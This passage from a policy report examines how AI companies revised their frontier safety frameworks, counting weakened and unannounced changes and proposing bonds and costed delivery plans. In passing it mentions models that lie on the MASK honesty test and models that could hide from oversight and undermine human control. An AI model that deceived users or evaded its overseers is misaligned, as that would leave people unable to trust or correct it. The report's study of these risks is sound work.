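The delay looks more like a result of haste than a lowball bid. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be first. Google said it had tested the model before release, and if so, it had already paid for the expensive part and only the write-up was late. The April document also reported that the model's hacking abilities had improved significantly but were not yet dangerous, so Google wasn't hiding a crossed threshold.

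Google was more careful with a later model. On 30 September 2026, it gave only a limited group access to Gemini 4 Argon, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. In October, Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages and covers independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. By then Google also had legal duties in California and Europe, so the voluntary promise may not explain its caution.

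### The threshold that lost its number

Google's framework is built around capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". One covers AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, which Google published the week before the Paris summit, a model reached this level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Under version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the model must have "been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

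The new wording has no number, and its baseline can move. Suppose Northlake's models improved by 10 points a year between 2020 and 2024, then by 15, 22 and 33 points in the next three years. The 22-point gain is more than twice the 2020–2024 rate, so Northlake would have crossed the old threshold that year. But each year's gain is only about 50% larger than the one before, so if Northlake treats the previous year's pace as the historical rate, it may never have to call the acceleration substantial.

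Google also dropped the word "can". Under version 2.0, a model could reach the level as soon as it was able to accelerate research, but under version 3.0 it reaches the level only after it has accelerated research. Google partly makes up for this with "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level.

When it published version 3.0, Google said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest handling (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). That could honestly describe a decision to concentrate on the worst dangers, and the "2x" was only an example, so it never strictly bound the company. But most readers would expect a sharper definition to be more exact, and this one had become vaguer. The vaguer definition also fits poorly with the Seoul requirement that someone should be able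 to tell when a model has breached a threshold.

The missing number matters more now that AI does some of the research. In the Argon report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although models were automating parts of the work. The framework gives outsiders no figure for how much acceleration would be significant. Anthropic, by contrast, has used a doubling of progress as its threshold since February 2026.

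Google made other terms in version 3.0 more flexible. Zhu found that it had replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". Google had also promised earlier to update its safety cases (the written arguments that a model is safe enough) based on testing, but now said only that it might do so "if deemed necessary".

Version 3.0 also added a competitor clause. When Google decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider whether rivals' public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. This is one consideration among several, whereas OpenAI's clause is a separate exception. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise to announce that it is lowering its safeguards for this reason.

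In the same revision, Google also strengthened its commitments by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending its safety reviews to large-scale use of advanced research models inside the company. The announcement explained both additions, but Zhu found that it didn't fully identify any of the 17 commitments Google had weakened.

### Google tightens its terms

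Seven months later, on 17 April 2026, Google published version 3.1, which strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened. It was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous* (Rijo, 2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. For example, a model that could help someone carry out a smaller chemical attack may now trigger an assessment and safeguards even if it couldn't help with a catastrophic one. Another tracked level covers models with enough situational awareness, and enough ability to hide from basic oversight, that Google can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control. In version 3.0, Google called its treatment of this danger "illustrative only". It now promises periodic risk assessments of any model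 that reaches this level, including assessments of its own internal use of the model.

Google also raised the security it recommends for models that could be dangerous if used by weapon-makers, hackers or manipulators. The higher standard is meant to address insiders and well-resourced criminals as well as ordinary thieves. Possible measures include background checks, dedicated insider-threat teams, and staff ready to respond to incidents at any hour. Anthropic had lowered its own standard eleven months earlier, when it excluded many of its employees from the threats its security had to stop.

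*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, calls the update a meaningful improvement but finds the new governance section thin. Google doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. The reviewer also wants a clearer distinction between significant and severe harm, since nothing else separates the two thresholds for weapons.

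Google loosened some details of its framework. It had promised to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises only to review it that often. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, Google may now move the alert threshold as part of its response. This could sensibly correct an oversensitive threshold, but it could also suppress warranted alerts. Neither edit appears in Google's change log.

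The higher security standard may also have required little new work. Google writes that its security "may commonly exceed" the levels it recommends. It can also still accept a lower level if it judges that level adequate, such as when it matches the security of similar models elsewhere. A large technology company probably had people on call at night before April 2026. Even so, a company that wanted easier terms had no reason to write stricter ones.

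### Meta's two revisions

Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in time for the Paris summit. By 28 March 2025 it had replaced the file with an altered one with the same version number. Zhu found two material changes.

One change narrowed the whole framework. It had covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones, but Meta deleted "match or", so a model that only matched its rivals no longer counted. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced, so the framework now covered less than Meta had promised in Seoul. The other change replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" as what a model had to help bring about before Meta would withhold it.

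Meta released its Llama 4 models about a week later. The timing is suspicious, because a company could use the narrower scope to argue that a model that had only caught up was exempt. There is no public evidence that Meta did this, and a lawyer may just have been tidying the text. Emails about the edit would help settle the question. Meta did publish a safety report for Llama 4, though Nolan and Kahn noted complaints that it was short and lacked detail.

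Meta was more open about its 2026 revision. Under version 1.1, it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level, and would work on safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate. Version 2 replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", a change Meta listed in its change log. Meta may now release such a model if it has "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

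Both versions aim for moderate risk, so this is less of a retreat than the headline suggests. Suppose Northlake's model could help make a weapon, but its filters block nearly all such requests. Under the old rule, Northlake would keep the model in-house by default. Under the new one, it can sell the model once it is satisfied with its evidence about the filters. Unlike the old rule, the new one requires proof that the safeguards survive a determined attacker. But Meta judges the proof, and a company that wants to launch may be easily convinced.

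Version 2 also contains 57 commitments with no counterpart in version 1.1, the most that Zhu found in any revision. Among the older commitments, Meta strengthened 13 and weakened, removed or relocated 11. The change log has seven entries, so someone who read only the log would miss many of the improvements. This makes it less likely that Meta wrote the log mainly to advertise them.

### xAI's drafts

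xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft, dated 10 February 2025. It issued a second draft ten days later with a single material change, which weakened the text. In the draft, xAI had said it planned to publish an updated version within three months, or by about 10 May. The next version is dated 20 August, more than three months late.

A company can easily meet a deadline by publishing a draft, because it counts as having published on time but can still say that nothing is final. In a public tender, a city would normally reject a bid marked "draft", but the governments at the Seoul summit had no procedure for rejecting one.

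In the August version, xAI changed who would test its safeguards, which weakened its promise to have outsiders attack them. Two days later it replaced the file without updating its date. The new file removed "AISI" from the organisations it credited with helping to identify topics for xAI's biological weapons filter. Zhu didn't count this edit as material.

xAI's rules also included one of the few numbers in any framework that outsiders could easily check. It would release a model only if the model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether AI models lie. This was a lenient limit, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. xAI had said it planned to add thresholds based on other tests. In June 2026 it did the opposite, replacing the number with a general procedure for deciding whether each risk is acceptable.

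Losing such a weak limit may not have made xAI's models much more dangerous, and a broad assessment could be better than one test. But the change removed an easy way to check whether the company was keeping its promise. If the models' scores had been approaching the limit of one in two, the timing would suggest that xAI was trying to avoid a breach, but if they were far below it, the company had little to gain.

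Zhu looked for a change log, announcement or other account of xAI's four revisions and found none. This is the clearest broken promise in the three companies' records, because the Seoul text lets a company's approach evolve only if the company publicly explains why. Writing a page of reasons would have taken an afternoon, so the silence looks more like indifference to the promise than an attempt to save money, although embarrassing reasons could also explain it.

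### Comparing the three

Zhu's counts show how differently the companies changed their terms. Commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere count as weakened.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 2, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
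| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The six tests for a lowball promise give a fuller comparison:

| Test | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit terms | Comparison with rivals, added in 2025 | Narrower scope, added within weeks | Draft status at the start |
| Insiders' expectations | It expected the framework to "evolve substantially" | No public record | It planned a revised version within three months |
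| Timing | Research threshold loosened a year before Google reported no significant acceleration | Scope narrowed about a week before Llama 4 | Final version late; number dropped in June 2026 |
| Benefits first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direction | Looser, then stricter | Slightly stricter, with many additions | Mostly looser |
| Substitute protection | Partial | Evidence that safeguards withstand attack | A general procedure in place of a number |

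xAI behaved most like a lowball bidder. It signed in Seoul, met the deadline with a draft, missed its own date for a revised version and later dropped its clearest number without explanation. But this record fits mere talk just as well. The stricter revision of December 2025 is also awkward for the lowball theory. Internal records could separate the two explanations by showing whether the MASK limit ever affected a release.

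Google looks more like a firm learning how hard its commitments are to keep. It had a framework before the Seoul summit required one, loosened it after some experience, and then tightened other parts. It also loosened the research threshold well before that threshold seemed likely to constrain the company, which counts against a planned underbid. Google's use of the word "sharpened" is harder to defend, but a misleading announcement isn't evidence that the original promise was insincere.

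Meta is harder to classify because its two revisions suggest different strategies. The quiet edit of March 2025 resembles a renegotiation in its timing and direction. The 2026 revision looks more like efficient adaptation, since Meta announced the main loosening and asked for new evidence in return. Different people may have been responsible for each revision, and Meta may not have had a single strategy.

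### What the stricter revisions prove

The lowball theory doesn't explain why Google and Meta volunteered stricter terms in 2026, when nobody could have held them to more than their existing voluntary pledges. If underbidding fully explained commitments across the industry, revisions like these should be rare.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, California's law on frameworks took effect in January 2026, and European rules were also pushing companies to describe their procedures in more detail. A firm that writes down what a law requires hasn't raised its bid voluntarily. Second, the counts weight every commitment equally, although a promise to hold back a finished model can burden a company far more than a promise to review a document. Northlake could add twenty reporting duties, remove one pause commitment and appear much stricter in the table.

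The better test is whether a company restores a burdensome limit it had dropped. Google had a good opportunity to do this in April 2026, when it rewrote the part of its framework that covers AI research. It kept the 2025 wording for the acceleration threshold and did not restore the "2x".

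## What the revisions have in common

Five companies, including Google, have removed a number from their frameworks. OpenAI dropped its promise to test a model each time its effective compute doubled, and Anthropic dropped a similar promise to test at each fourfold increase. xAI dropped its limit on dishonest answers. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had promised to test a model early if its performance grew sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced that rule with separate criteria for context, use and impact.

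Dropping a badly chosen number makes sense, and in the same revision Anthropic added a new one for AI that speeds up research. But numbers are the easiest part of a framework for outsiders to check. Five examples are too few to show whether companies usually loosen their frameworks when they revise them. Zhu tried to find out by counting the changes across the industry.

### Counting one promise at a time

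Zhu's September 2026 study starts from every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks. Five of the companies had never issued a second labelled version. The other seven had made 19 revisions in total. The study's main figures come from 12 of these revisions, each a pair of consecutive versions.

For each pair of versions, Zhu lists the commitments in the older one and looks for their counterparts in the newer one. A commitment is any statement in which the company takes on a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu codes each one as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to another document or a list of recommendations. A commitment that appears only in the newer version counts as added. If a change makes a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu codes it as weakened. A commitment that goes through three revisions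 counts three times, so the study's 710 entries represent fewer than 710 separate commitments.

Microsoft, for example, used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework. It now promises one at least every twelve months, so Zhu codes the promise as weakened.

Zhu then classifies each change by what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the reader would learn only which commitment, or which kind of commitment, had changed. In its log, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence", which doesn't reveal that the discussions became rarer, so that change is partially announced. A change is silent if the account omits it.

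The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account doesn't identify. If a revision has M material changes, of which S are silent and P are partially announced, there are two versions of the rate:

- Strict rate = (S + P) / M
- Lenient rate = S / M

Suppose Northlake changes ten commitments. In its changelog, it explains four of the changes, hints at three and omits three. The share of unexplained changes is 60% if hints count as unexplained (the strict rate) and 30% if they don't (the lenient rate).

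### Mostly looser, and often unannounced

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Another 231 commitments did not materially change. So in a typical revision, about 43% of the old commitments lost force, 43% stayed the same and 14% became stronger.

Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions, and the other four are all xAI's. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes, including additions. Of these changes, 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient reading.

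| Company | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2 revisions) | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% | 24% |
| OpenAI (1) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% | 27% |
| Meta (1) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft (1) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (1) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI (4) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

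(Zhu's counts for Google differ by one between tables, which doesn't affect the overall percentages.)

Longer explanations didn't necessarily identify a larger share of the material changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words but identified only 28 of 86. Google described version 3.1 in 358 words and identified 14 of 27, the highest share among the eight revisions. California has required large developers to publish a justification for material changes since January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

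Companies were less open about loosening a promise than about tightening one. On the strict reading, they were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The gap went the same way in every revision except Anthropic's version 2.0, or seven of the eight. On the lenient reading, the figures were almost equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a change whether they were weakening or strengthening a promise, but they were less likely to reveal that the new terms were looser than that they were tighter. Google, for example, claimed to have "sharpened" its thresholds and did not reveal that they were looser.

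Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that staff who write a changelog in a large organisation may record only the changes they meant to make and not notice the rest. That would leave gaps, but there is no obvious reason why the gaps should favour the company. The second is decoupling, in which an organisation displays one thing and does another. Decoupling would explain why the gaps favour the company, but so would staff being proud of what they have added, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

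### How far to trust the figures

One of Anthropic's Claude language models helped with the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the entries individually, spot-checked the rest, and later re-examined 249 where repeat runs disagreed with the existing codes. No other person coded anything independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether and how a commitment had changed, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. Agreement on that question was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

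The finding that most changes weaken commitments is therefore sturdier than the findings about silence. Rechecking moved the share of weakenings only from 77% to 75% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%, but it cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed entries, so the checks can't rule out a bias in the rules themselves. (The models didn't obviously favour their maker, since 88% of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments count as weakenings.)

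The rates also depend on the size of the unit counted. If Zhu had split one promise into three, Zhu would have counted three silent changes instead of one when the changelog was vague. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The main figures also omit some important revisions. Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five of its eight revisions. Zhu treats these five as having no silent changes and leaves them out of the twelve. One of them is version 2.2, in which Anthropic excluded more of its own employees from the threats its security had to stop. Zhu did trace version 3.1 as a check and found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy.

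The 75% figure also leaves out 173 additions. If each addition counted as an improvement, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. Neither figure measures safety, because every change counts equally, whether it adds a "may" or removes a "must".

Nobody has done a similar count for another industry, so it isn't clear whether the AI companies are unusual. Airlines and banks may also loosen voluntary policies more often than they tighten them. A one-sided record also doesn't prove that the original promises were dishonest, for the reasons Eliasson and Fosgerau gave about transport forecasts.

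### Pause commitments in the AI Safety Index

Zhu gives a pause commitment the same weight as a promise to hold a meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judges pause commitments specifically, and concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if their models approach dangerous limits.

For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas covering 37 indicators. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic received the best grade for its framework, a B−. xAI, which is not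 among the four, got a D.

The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer founded Encode, the advocacy group that disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company that opposes such a ban could lose marks for its opinion.

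The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. But it covers changes of very different sizes. Anthropic removed its general promise. Meta had banned the release of high-risk models, but can now release them if there is strong evidence that they are safe. OpenAI still promises to halt development of a critical model, but can now adjust its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. The evidence also stops before Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their training later in the year.

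According to the Future of Life Institute, both companies had endorsed the option of pausing by June, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

### What a rival has to do

Three companies have put a similar condition into their frameworks, in the form of a competitor clause. The terms vary a lot:

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, September 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
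|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the company's first framework | 13 months | 16 months | 16 months | 29 months |
| What a rival must do | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Have an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Offer equally capable public models with few safeguards | Be close behind without a strong case that it is safe |
| Effect | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Google may take this into account | The promise to delay doesn't apply |
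| Limit | None stated | Safeguards must stay stricter than the rival's | None stated | Board and Trust must agree if the decision depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| Public notice | Acknowledge the overall risk | Announce the change | None promised | Explain in a Risk Report |

OpenAI's clause is the most careful of the four, since outsiders can check both the announcement and the comparison with the rival. Anthropic's latest terms are the weakest, because ordinary market competition is enough to release the company from its promise, but they require the most senior approval. Meta has no comparable clause, but its quiet edit of March 2025 could have had a similar effect. After the edit, its framework covered only models more capable than all others, so a Meta model could fall out of scope if a rival had an equally good one.

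Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the industry's standards slip over time. Three leading companies adopted such clauses within a year, so each now has more reason to expect the others to loosen their safeguards under pressure. A company that keeps a strict promise now expects to lose more business than it did when its rivals' promises were also strict.

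The clauses don't show that the companies planned their exits from the beginning. Anthropic's first framework had only a narrow emergency exception, OpenAI's had no competitor clause, and Google's still had none in version 2.0. The companies also don't seem to have relied on the clauses much. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation its pause promise was meant to avoid had not yet arisen, but it rewrote its policy anyway. OpenAI justified its handling of GPT-5.3-Codex by interpreting a different rule narrowly. Because a company can rewrite its own promises, a competitor clause is mainly useful for explaining in advance why it might depart from them.

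### How long before the promise would have bound

The lowball theory predicts that companies loosen a promise shortly before it becomes a burden, so the dates give a rough test:

| Change | Date | When the old promise would have bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds a competitor clause | 15 October 2024 | First release under third-level safeguards, 22 May 2025 | 7 months |
| Meta narrows the scope of its framework | By 28 March 2025 | Release of Llama 4, if it only matched its rivals | About a week |
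| OpenAI rewrites its framework | 15 April 2025 | First release of a model treated as high | 3 months |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders | 14 May 2025 | The same release on 22 May 2025 | 8 days |
| Google drops "2x" | 22 September 2025 | Apparently not by October 2026 | Over a year |
| OpenAI reads its misalignment rule narrowly | February 2026 | Release of GPT-5.3-Codex | None |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | 24 February 2026 | Finding that it had met the research threshold, 10 November 2026 | 8½ months |
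| xAI drops its honesty limit | 30 June 2026 | The next release, if its score was too high | Unknown |

OpenAI's computing pledge isn't in the table because OpenAI never revised it.

The changes that drew the most attention came months before the old terms would have applied. The three that came within about a week of a release were all narrow: two deleted words in Meta's text, a redefinition of "insider" and a disputed reading of one table. If any of these companies were escaping promises at the last minute, they did it through small edits that an outsider watching only for dramatic announcements would have missed.

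The long gaps are less reassuring than they look, because a company knows what to expect from a model well before releasing it. Anthropic's change came late by that standard, because it dropped its pause commitment two weeks after saying that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its two research thresholds.

Openness also makes a company look worse on this test. Anthropic published a dated redline of version 2.2, so anyone can see that the company redefined insiders eight days before a release. xAI did not explain its changes and, in August 2025, replaced a file without changing its date.

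### The cases and the six tests

| Case | Exit terms at the start | Insiders' expectations | Timing | Benefits first | Direction | Substitute protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Two, both open to argument | Probably to continue existing practices | No loosening to date | Yes | Slightly stricter | None needed |
| Anthropic, 2023–25 | Narrow emergency exception | Mixed | 8 days to 7 months ahead | Yes | Both ways | Strong on misuse, none promised for insiders |
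| Anthropic's pause commitment | The same exception, widened in 2024 | Hoped governments would help | 8½ months ahead | Yes | Looser | Reports, then a short delay |
| OpenAI's computing pledge | None, but very loose wording | Its alignment head took it seriously; budget holders' views unknown | Fell short as soon as it cost anything | Yes | Less than promised | More testing, no stated amount |
| OpenAI's framework | Freely amendable | Expected thresholds to change | Same day to 3 months ahead | Probably | Both ways | Partial, but extensive for Astra |
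| Google | Freely amendable | Expected it to "evolve substantially" | Over a year ahead | Yes | Looser, then stricter | Partial |
| Meta | Freely amendable | No public record | About a week ahead in one case | Yes | Slightly stricter | Evidence that safeguards withstand attack |
| xAI | Marked as a draft | Planned a revised version within three months | Unknown | Yes | Mostly looser | A general procedure |

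The column on benefits barely helps tell the cases apart, since every company gained something when it made its promise. The column on insiders would be the most useful, but it has the least in it. The public record contains remarks by researchers and executives, mostly made afterwards, but no budget or plan from the time of a promise.

### Which explanation fits which case

The vague pledges that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 can be explained as empty talk, and the pledges that were easy to keep need no explanation. The pledge to secure model weights may have been a lowball bid.

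Anthropic's early revisions fit honest underestimation and learning best, although underbidding explains the insider change nearly as well.

Changed conditions partly explain the decision to drop the pause commitment. The most likely explanation for the rest is that Anthropic made an honest mistake in 2023 by not working out what it would do if governments didn't help.

The computing pledge is the most likely case of underbidding. OpenAI had promised a share of computing power it already had, so neither a rival's conduct nor a new discovery easily explains the shortfall. Either nobody meant to keep the promise or nobody had worked out what it would require, and the missing formula makes the second slightly more likely.

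OpenAI's framework shows that a suspicious renegotiation doesn't have to mean the original bid was dishonest. The company had good technical reasons for some of its 2025 changes. Its later reading of the rules for GPT-5.3-Codex was convenient, but a company can take advantage of a badly drafted rule without having drafted it badly on purpose. Contractors likewise take advantage of flaws in the plans that they hadn't expected when they bid.

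Learning best explains Google's revisions and Meta's in 2026. Meta's March 2025 edit could be either tidying or an escape from its commitments, and xAI's record looks more like talk than a plan.

Underbidding is therefore possible in most of these cases, but isn't clearly the best explanation in any of them.

### The best argument on each side

The case for underbidding is strongest when the companies are considered together. Four rivals weakened the same promise, the one that could cost them the most. Honest mistakes might have varied more, with one company misjudging its filters, another its security and a third its tests. Three of the four wrote terms that refer to competitors' conduct, though all of them already had competitors when they made their promises. As with a road operator that asks for new terms because of something it could have foreseen at signing, this raises the suspicion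 that they did foresee the problem.

The weakness in this argument is that the companies' mistakes weren't independent, so similar retreats can come from a shared error as easily as from a shared strategy. The companies build similar products, hire from the same pool of people and face the same competition. If one of them underestimated how hard it would be to stop while others went ahead, the rest probably did too.

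The best evidence against underbidding is what the companies did when safety became expensive. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 third-level safeguards when it could have declared them unnecessary, and delayed its next model nine months after removing the promise that might have required a delay. OpenAI held up valuable training runs on Astra and paid for extensive monitoring. Companies that made their promises only to collect the benefits would be unlikely to make these choices.

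But this evidence covers only two companies, and both slowed down in a year of alarming incidents and close public attention. OpenAI's framework required a halt, so the company's partial pause may have been less than it had promised. Conduct in 2026 is also only indirect evidence of what executives expected in 2023. A company might have made a promise cynically and become frightened later, when its models turned out to be as dangerous as the ones the promise was written for.

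## Contract terms that make a lowball promise costly from the start

Public buyers usually can't tell which low bids are dishonest, so they use contract terms that make it expensive to win with an offer the bidder won't or can't honour. Companies and governments could write similar terms into AI safety promises.

### Performance bonds

A performance bond is money that a contractor forfeits if it doesn't do the job. In American construction, a company called a surety guarantees the money. If the contractor fails, the surety helps finish the work or pays the buyer up to the amount of the bond.

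Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk (2003), in *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*, modelled how bonds restrain firms that bid low because they can abandon a job that loses money. Suppose a job will cost either 80 or 120, with equal probability. A firm with plenty of money must bid 100 to break even. A firm with only 5 in assets can break even at 85, because it would earn 5 if the job costs 80 and lose only its 5 if the job costs 120, leaving the buyer to pay the rest. The firm closest to bankruptcy can therefore bid the lowest and win the contract.

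Inviting more bidders can make lowballing worse, because it raises the chance that one of them is desperate. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2022) found that advertising American defence contracts more widely lowered initial prices but led to more overruns and delays.

If the buyer demands a bond, a surety will charge the weak firm about 15 for taking on its risk, so the firm has to bid 100 like everyone else. The surety also has reason to check the firm's finances and skills first. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, studied US government contracts from 2005 to 2015, using variation in the project size above which construction contracts need a bond. Bonds reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. Even after paying for the bonds, the government saved about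 4% of its construction budget.

An AI company with billions in the bank resembles the firm with nothing to lose, because nobody can take its money when it breaks a voluntary promise. A bond would change that if it were big enough. Let g be what the company gains by breaking the promise, B the size of the bond, and p the chance that the company forfeits the bond if it breaks the promise. Breaking the promise then costs pB on average, so the company has no financial reason to do it if pB ≥ g, or

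B ≥ g/p.

Suppose a company would gain $200 million by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, and would have a 40% chance of forfeiting the bond if it did. To offset that gain, the bond must be at least $200 million ÷ 0.4, or $500 million. With a judge who caught 80% of breaches, the minimum would fall to $250 million.

A bond can also deter a company from making a lowball promise in the first place. In the earlier example, Northlake and its rival Southmere each gained 20 by promising to hold back unsafe models. Holding back a model would cost 50, and dropping the promise only 10. If each company also had to post a bond of 45 that it was certain to forfeit, dropping the promise would cost 55, so both would keep it. Northlake, which sees a 60% chance of having to hold back a model, would expect to lose 30 and wouldn't make the promise. Southmere, which sees a 30% chance, would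 expect to lose 15 and still would. (If Southmere has honestly underestimated the chance, the bond gives it a reason to check.)

### Reputation as a bond

A company that breaks a promise may also lose recruits, customers and the trust of officials. These losses work like a bond, except that nobody has set their value. If the company would also lose reputation worth R whenever it forfeited the bond, the condition becomes p(B + R) ≥ g. With R at $150 million, the bond in the hypothetical example could fall from $500 million to $350 million. No bond would be needed if R were at least $500 million.

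Reputation alone is most likely to keep a company to its promise when outsiders can easily see a breach and the people who relied on the promise can go elsewhere. It may be enough for a promise to publish a safety report with each model. It works badly for the security of model weights, which outsiders can't inspect, and when all the leading companies loosen the same promise, because a disappointed employee then has no stricter employer to join.

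### Who would hold the money and judge a breach

A bank or surety could hold the bond under terms that the company can't change alone. The company should name a panel of judges when it makes the promise, and it shouldn't be able to dismiss them later. The judges would need the kind of secure access to non-public information that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes for outside experts who verify companies' safety claims. Forfeited money could go to independent safety research, as long as none of it goes to the judges or the company's rivals.

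A performance bond on a safety commitment would work mainly as a deterrent, because nobody can recall a stolen model or undo a reckless release. In construction, by contrast, the surety can hire someone else to finish the bridge. An AI company's bond would pay out when the company broke its promise, even if nobody was hurt, whereas the catastrophe bonds proposed in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) would cover extreme losses that ordinary insurance can't handle.

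A bond can fail because it is too small or because the judge makes mistakes. If a month's lead over rivals were worth $2 billion, a company could break its promise to gain that lead, forfeit a $500 million bond, and still come out ahead. If the judge wrongly found a breach in 5% of cases, an honest company would expect to lose $25 million on the same bond and might therefore promise nothing.

Large bonds also shut out smaller companies. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that the bonds on large American infrastructure projects have effectively priced out some bidders. Some states responded by requiring bonds for as little as a quarter of a project's cost, which backfired on a highway project in Indiana. But Calveras and colleagues conclude that the American custom of bonding the full contract price can be excessive. An AI bond needs to match the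 gain from breaking the promise rather than the size of the company.

### Checking whether a promise is realistic

A buyer can also reject a bid that looks too cheap. Italian engineers do this by asking the bidder to justify its price. In a sample of roadworks auctions from 2006 to 2011, Decarolis found that the engineers disqualified the bid with the steepest discount about 10% of the time.

These checks take time. After Turin returned to awarding contracts on price, the city took 24 to 34 days longer to choose a winner. The county, which seems to have checked bids more carefully, took 35 to 59 days longer. Decarolis concludes that checking bids prevents performance from getting worse but reduces the initial savings by a third, partly because firms that expect a check offer smaller discounts. This conclusion rests largely on comparing two authorities. Across individual contracts, the length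 of the check had almost no correlation with overruns or delays.

For an AI company, the equivalent would be to publish a costed delivery plan with the promise. Suppose Northlake promises filters that block 99% of dangerous requests within a year. Its plan would give the best result so far, the number of engineers and chips assigned to the work each quarter, the cost of outside testing, and what Northlake will do if it misses the target. A reviewer who finds the plan inadequate can object before anyone relies on the promise. A government could refuse to announce a pledge until it had seen such a plan.

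With a plan like this, OpenAI's safety team could have checked the chips it received after the 2023 computing pledge against a published number. Later investigators would also have had a record of what the company expected when it made the promise.

Reviewers would find an AI plan harder to judge than a road contract. Italian engineers estimate a road's cost from an official regional price list, but none exists for a safeguard that nobody has built. A detailed security plan could also help thieves, so outside reviewers would have to read part of it in confidence. A company could also avoid awkward questions by promising only what it already does, much as Italian firms offered smaller discounts.

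### Scoring companies on what they delivered

A buyer that awards contracts regularly can reward firms that kept their earlier promises. Acea, an electricity and water utility in the Rome area, tried this with the contractors that maintain its power grid. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) studies the results.

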